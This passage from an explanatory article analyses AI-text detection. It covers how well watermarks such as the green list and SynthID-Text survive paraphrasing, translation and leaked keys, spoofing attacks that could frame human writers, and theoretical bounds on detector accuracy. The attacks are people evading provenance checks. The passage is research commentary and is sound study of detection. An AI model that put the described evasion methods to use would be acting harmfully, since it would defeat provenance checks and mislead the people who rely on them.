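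Their compromise computes a secret number for each of the four tokens and uses the lowest to seed the list. If paraphrasing removes two of the four, the detector still has an even chance of recovering the right list. In their tests, a version of this scheme survived GPT-3.5's rewriting better than the original one-token scheme. But it gives up some secrecy because only one token sets the seed, even though an outsider doesn't know which.

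Watermarks don't survive paraphrasing if the key leaks. In a test in *OpenMarkX*, the attacker had the key and kept the lowest-scoring of eight rewrites. The green-list detector then detected none of the resulting texts at a 1% false positive rate.

Longer seeds also don't protect the retrieval detector, which can mistake a human-written text for AI output if its database contains a rephrasing of that text. Sadasivan and colleagues consider this attack easier than spoofing a watermark. It is arguably also more troubling, because a teacher could use it to frame a student. Zero-shot detectors and trained classifiers had a milder version of the problem. When the group placed one human passage that a detector had wrongly scored as AI-like in front of other human passages, TPR at 1% FPR dropped sharply for most of these detectors.

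### SynthID-Text and other recent watermarks

Google uses a different watermark, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini chatbot. The model draws several candidate tokens and chooses one through a knockout tournament, using scores derived from a secret key. The detector checks whether the tokens in a text have unusually high scores.

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that "future Claude models will generate text that contains a watermark" (Bergmann, 2026, *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*). Anthropic built its system on SynthID-Text, according to Simons (2026) in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text*, so the robustness of this design now matters for two of the largest AI developers.

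*Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared ten watermarks under the same attacks and found that SynthID-Text held up about as well as the green list. The table shows the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate on academic text from Qwen2.5-14B. The last row shows a simpler scheme that uses the same green list at every position.

| Watermark | No attack | Lighter DIPPER rewrite | Heavier DIPPER rewrite | Into French and back |
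|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 99.3% | 66.7% | 48.5% | 22.2% |
| SynthID-Text | 99.8% | 65.4% | 49.8% | 23.2% |
| Fixed green list | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.7% | 92.1% |

The fixed list did far better because changing one word no longer affects how the next is scored. This design resists paraphrasing best, but it is also the most exposed to spoofing because an outsider has only one list to learn.

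Even the fixed list failed against a stronger paraphraser. One rewrite by ChatGPT brought every watermark in the comparison below 30%, and the sturdier ones fell below 15% after a few rounds. Liang and colleagues suggest such an attack may be outside the scope of their study, since they assume an attacker has only models weaker than the one that wrote the text. That assumption is harder to defend in 2026, when anyone can download a capable model that adds no watermark.

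Whether a watermark survives also depends on the model that writes the text. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, point out that in the same benchmark and under the same attack, the green list's detection rate was 85.8% on the old OPT-1.3B but 33.4% on Llama 3. Much of the evidence from 2023 comes from OPT and the first LLaMA, so it may overstate how well watermarks survive paraphrasing.

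More recent results are mostly worse for watermarks. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) reports 99.9% detection for SynthID-Text on unaltered text, 35.1% after paraphrasing, and under 2% after translation into German or French. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) introduces a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through only some of their parts. Its detector identified 34.9% of texts from one model and 57.0% from another after one rewrite by the small Qwen2.5-7B. In *VOW* (2026), none of the watermarks tested remained reliably detectable after rewriting by either GPT-3.5 Turbo or the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna.

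Tamim and Khan also ran their own test, in which paraphrasing removed nearly every watermark that their detectors had found. This result deserves little weight because they used only 30 texts per method, and the detectors missed 70% to 83% of the watermarked texts before any paraphrasing, which suggests that the passages or settings were unsuitable.

These figures don't transfer directly to Gemini or Claude. Liang and colleagues ran SynthID-Text on other companies' models, and Tamim and Khan used an open-source version, so neither tested a production system. Google and Anthropic may use different settings, and their models' word choices may leave more or less room for a watermark. The EU's AI Act requires marking of AI-generated content to be robust only "as far as this is technically feasible", so a watermark that performs poorly could still comply.

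## What does the bound on detector performance prove?

Experiments can show that particular detectors fail, but they can't rule out a better one. Sadasivan and colleagues therefore also proved a limit on how well any text detector can perform, including those nobody has built yet. The limit depends only on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text.

### Total variation distance

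TV measures how far apart two probability distributions are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap at all. Suppose that people and a language model can answer some question in only four ways, with these probabilities:

| Answer | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 70% |
| B | 30% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 10% |
| D | 10% | 0% |

TV is half the sum of the differences between the columns, which is (30 + 10 + 10 + 10)/2 = 30 percentage points, or 0.3. The other 0.7 is the overlap, the sum of the smaller number in each row.

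TV is also the largest gap between TPR and FPR that any detector can achieve. In this example, the best detector flags only answer A, so it flags 70% of AI answers and 40% of human ones, a gap of 30 points. Also flagging B would raise those rates to 90% and 70%, shrinking the gap to 20 points.

Schnell expresses the limit as an error rate. If half of all texts are AI-generated, even the best detector misclassifies (1 − TV)/2 of them, which is 35% here. Perfect detection requires a TV of 1, which means the model never produces a text that a person might also write.

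### From TV to AUROC

Because no detector can achieve a gap wider than TV, every threshold satisfies

TPR ≤ FPR + TV

and TPR can't exceed 1. AUROC is the area under the curve of TPR against FPR. The highest curve these limits allow starts at a height of TV, rises in a straight line until it reaches 1, and stays there. It leaves out only a triangle in the upper left corner of the unit square, with two sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting the triangle's area gives the theorem:

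AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The table shows what this allows. Its second column is a guaranteed minimum for the best possible detector, explained below.

| TV | Best detector's AUROC, at least | Best detector's AUROC, at most | TPR at 1% FPR, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.945 | 0.994 | 90% |

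Sadasivan and colleagues suggest that a good detector should catch about 90% of AI texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human texts. This requires a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.89 between the distributions of AI and human text, so the two can overlap by no more than 11%. At a TV of 0.5, an AUROC of 0.875 may still be possible, but a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts will miss at least 49% of AI texts.

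The best detector often falls short of the upper bound. In the four-answer example, the bound is 0.755 but the best detector's AUROC is 0.67. Sadasivan and colleagues mention that the bound is also out of reach for two bell curves of the same shape. If such curves have a TV of 0.89, the best TPR at 1% FPR is about 81%.

They did prove that, for any distribution of human text, some AI distribution makes the bound exact. A share of that AI's output equal to TV would be texts no person would write. The AI would avoid the texts people write most often and produce all other texts with the same probability as people do. Real models probably don't behave this way, since they tend to favour predictable wording.

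In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) make the stronger claim that the best detector, which compares how probable a text is under each distribution, reaches the bound for every pair of distributions. However, their proof shows only that the gap between TPR and FPR equals TV at one threshold, while reaching the bound requires this over a range of thresholds. One such threshold guarantees an AUROC of at least 1/2 + TV/2, the minimum in the table, because the best detector's ROC curve can't dip below the straight lines that join the point for that threshold to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1).

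### Single groups and single texts

The inequality holds for any pair of distributions, so it also applies to one group of writers. Suppose the TV between a model's output and professional copywriters' prose is only 0.2. A detector that catches 90% of the model's output must then flag at least 70% of the copywriters' texts. If copywriters wrote 2% of the human texts in a test, flagging 70% of their texts would add only 1.4 percentage points to the overall FPR. A detector could therefore look accurate on average and be useless for this group.

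Sadasivan and colleagues also apply the inequality to rewordings of a single watermarked text. The chance of finding the watermark in a paraphraser's version is at most the chance of finding it in a person's version plus the TV between the two kinds of rewording. They conclude that if a paraphraser rewords text much as people do, either it can remove the watermark or the detector will flag some people's writing.

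This is weaker than it sounds, because human rewording doesn't always remove a watermark. Graduate students who tried to remove a strong watermark by hand left enough of it to detect in long texts, and a paraphraser that imitated them perfectly would do the same. Kirchenbauer and colleagues add that nobody had demonstrated an ideal paraphraser. But an attacker doesn't need one, because a rewrite can destroy the watermark without reading like human writing.

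### Does TV shrink as models improve?

The theorem is standard statistics. The conclusion that detection will get harder also depends on the assumption that TV shrinks as models improve, and the evidence for that assumption is much weaker.

TV is very hard to measure for real text. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token sequences, so even a huge sample would miss most of them. Sadasivan and colleagues therefore used simplified settings. They trained small LSTMs, an older type of neural network, on synthetic text whose distribution they knew. Across different vocabularies and text lengths, larger networks consistently had a lower TV. They also compared GPT-2 models of different sizes after collapsing the vocabulary into five groups of tokens, and TV again fell with size.

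Collapsing the vocabulary into five groups makes total variation (TV) measurable but hides differences between words in the same group. This can lower TV but never raise it, so the true distance may be much larger. The true distance also may not follow the same trend, because a larger model could match the human mix of groups better while its choice of words within them became less human.

The June 2023 version of the paper had a third test, using OpenAI's GPT-3 models Ada, Babbage and Curie, from least to most capable. The group gave each model the first 100 tokens of a human text and used a classifier to estimate the TV between the model's continuation and the human one. On general web text, Curie had the lowest estimated TV, but Babbage's was higher than Ada's. On scientific abstracts, the estimate fell from Ada to Babbage to Curie at most lengths. A classifier can only give a lower bound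 on TV, so a lower estimate may mean that it missed some differences.

None of these models is a modern chatbot, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues doubt that the assumption holds for chatbots. They argue that standard training rewards output less varied than typical human text. Companies and their customers rarely want a model to write like a random person, and may prefer a polished professional voice or text that is clearer and more accurate than most people's. A model that always wrote in one person's voice would also be easy to distinguish from the general population.

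Sadasivan and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't assume a single distribution for all humans. It applies equally to one politician's speeches and a model prompted to imitate them. Their warning also concerns people trying to evade detection, who can choose a model that writes more like a person. This answers the objection to the theorem but leaves open how close an imitation can get.

The theorem also implies that TV is at least as large as any detector's TPR minus its FPR. In the 2026 audit *Synthetic Sources?*, two commercial detectors made no errors on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent models. Even if each true error rate were as high as 1.5%, TV would be at least 0.97 for texts of that kind. So capable models still write very differently from people when nobody is trying to hide it. But when detectors miss nearly all humanized text, that doesn't prove TV is small, because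 the detectors may be measuring the wrong differences.

### Large differences that detectors can't find

Kirchenbauer and colleagues favor the second explanation. They think detectors usually fail because nobody has a mathematical description of how human and AI text differ, and that the size of the difference matters much less.

Their example is a language model whose pseudorandom number generator always starts from the same number, or seed, so the model always gives the same answer to a given prompt. A person is extremely unlikely to write exactly that text, so TV is almost 1 and the theorem permits near-perfect detection. But this doesn't help a detector that has no information about which text the model will produce.

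Sadasivan and colleagues responded with their June 2023 theorem on pseudorandomness. For detectors that run in a realistic amount of time (formally, polynomial time), the AUROC bound is

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2 + ε

Here TV is the distance for a model that uses true randomness, and ε is a correction that becomes negligible as the seed gets longer. The correction is negligible because a fast detector that did noticeably better against pseudorandom text would also be a fast test for telling the generator's numbers from truly random ones, and no such test exists for a cryptographically strong generator.

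The theorem therefore requires a strong pseudorandom generator, which ordinary language-model software may not use, and a seed that the detector doesn't have. Sadasivan and colleagues note that someone evading detection can pick a random seed. A watermark avoids this problem because the detector has the key.

The two groups agree more than the exchange suggests, since both accept that text can be very far from human writing and still be undetectable in practice. This weakens the link between the theorem and the Maryland experiments, because a detector can fail after paraphrasing even if the paraphraser didn't reduce TV. After one rewrite of GPT-2 news, OpenAI's larger classifier still flagged 92.5% of the AI texts at 1% FPR, so TV was still around 0.9 or higher. DetectGPT caught only 8.4% of the same texts, which reflects its own limitations much more than the bound.

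### How more samples help

The AUROC bound applies to the detector's entire input. If that input is many posts from one social media account, the relevant TV is the distance between collections of posts, which is larger than the distance between single posts. Chakraborty and colleagues base their argument for detection on this. They show that if the samples are independent and all come from the same source, TV approaches 1 exponentially as the number of samples, n, grows.

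A standard bound shows how quickly this happens:

TV for n samples ≥ 1 − exp(−n × TV²/2)

Suppose the TV for one post is 0.1, so that a detector can catch at most 11% of AI posts at 1% FPR. To raise TV to 0.89, exp(−0.005n) must fall to 0.11, which takes about 440 posts. Chakraborty and colleagues use a slightly weaker bound, which gives about 580. Because the single-post TV is squared in the formula, halving it quadruples the number of posts needed. For a single-post TV of 0.01, the formula gives about 44,000 posts.

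These numbers are enough for any pair of distributions, but some pairs need far fewer posts. If 10% of a model's posts are ones that no person would write and the rest are indistinguishable from human posts, about 21 posts raise TV to 0.89. If the only difference is that AI posts have some feature 55% of the time and human posts have it 45% of the time, reaching 0.89 takes about 250 posts. In both cases, the TV for a single post is 0.1.

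*Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) shows that, in general, TV grows at least about as fast as √n and at most as fast as n until it gets close to 1. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, proves that no bound based only on the single-sample distances can close this gap. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2017) gives pairs, much like the 55% and 45% example, whose TV grows no faster than √n, so the number of samples needed to tell them apart must grow as 1/TV², where TV is the single-sample distance.

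Chakraborty and colleagues also give a formula for the number of samples needed to reach a target AUROC: n = ln(2/(1 − AUROC))/TV². For an AUROC of 0.9 and a TV of 0.1, this is about 300 samples. The formula relies on their mistaken claim that the best detector always reaches the upper bound, but the mistake has little effect. Using the guaranteed minimum and the standard bound above instead gives about 320 samples.

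Their experiments used news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs, and AI continuations of both. A simple classifier based on word counts reached an AUROC of 0.73 with one passage and 0.97 with two from the same source. If the scores followed bell curves, adding two independent ones would raise AUROC from 0.73 to only about 0.81. The researchers trained the classifier separately on pairs, so some of the improvement may come from the training.

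They also estimated that the best detector's AUROC rises from 0.58 using single words to 0.97 using six-word sequences. This is probably too optimistic, because most six-word sequences occur only once in a small collection. Two sets of human articles would also share few of them, so they too would look very different by this measure.

The tests of existing detectors are more convincing. The AUROC of OpenAI's classifiers and of ZeroGPT, a public detector, rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as passages got longer. Paraphrasing with Parrot lowered detection by about 15%, but detection still improved with longer passages.

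### One essay is not many samples

Sadasivan and colleagues object that real samples are often not independent. Each sentence in a paragraph usually relates to the one before it, so a detector that misjudges one is likely to misjudge the next. A teacher also can't reasonably ask a student for several versions of an essay to check who wrote it. The objection is weaker for social media accounts with hundreds of posts, but the owner of a bot could mix in human-written ones. If half of the posts were human, the TV per post would halve, and the number of posts that guarantees a given level of detector performance would quadruple.

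Chakraborty and colleagues also give a theorem for dependent samples. It assumes that a document's topics are independent of each other but that sentences within a topic can depend on one another. The strength of this dependence is ρ, which is 0 when the sentences are independent. Sentences are represented as numbers, and when ρ is 1, the average of the earlier sentences in a topic fully determines the expected value of the next. The number of samples required for detection grows with ρ and with the number of sentences per topic.

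They conclude that detection remains possible for any TV above zero, but their proof supports this only when the dependence is weak. For a long essay on a single topic with a TV of 0.1 per sentence, ρ has to be below about 0.05. Above that, detection may still be possible, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, however long the essay is. This limit applies to student essays, the case that Sadasivan and colleagues raised.

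Schnell sees no conflict between the two main results but adds a caution about the second. Extra text can't make the best possible detector worse, but guaranteeing that it brings the error down to zero requires further assumptions about how the two kinds of text differ.

Schnell also argues that there is no single distribution of human writing, or of AI writing, to put into either formula. A schoolchild in an exam writes differently from a novelist on a fifteenth draft, and a model's output changes with its version, its prompt and later editing. A detector for general use has to work for many pairs of human and AI distributions, so it needs enough text to separate the closest pair. By the standard bound, 18 independent samples are enough to raise a TV of 0.5 to 0.89, but a pair with a TV of 0.05 may need nearly 1,800 to reach the same level.
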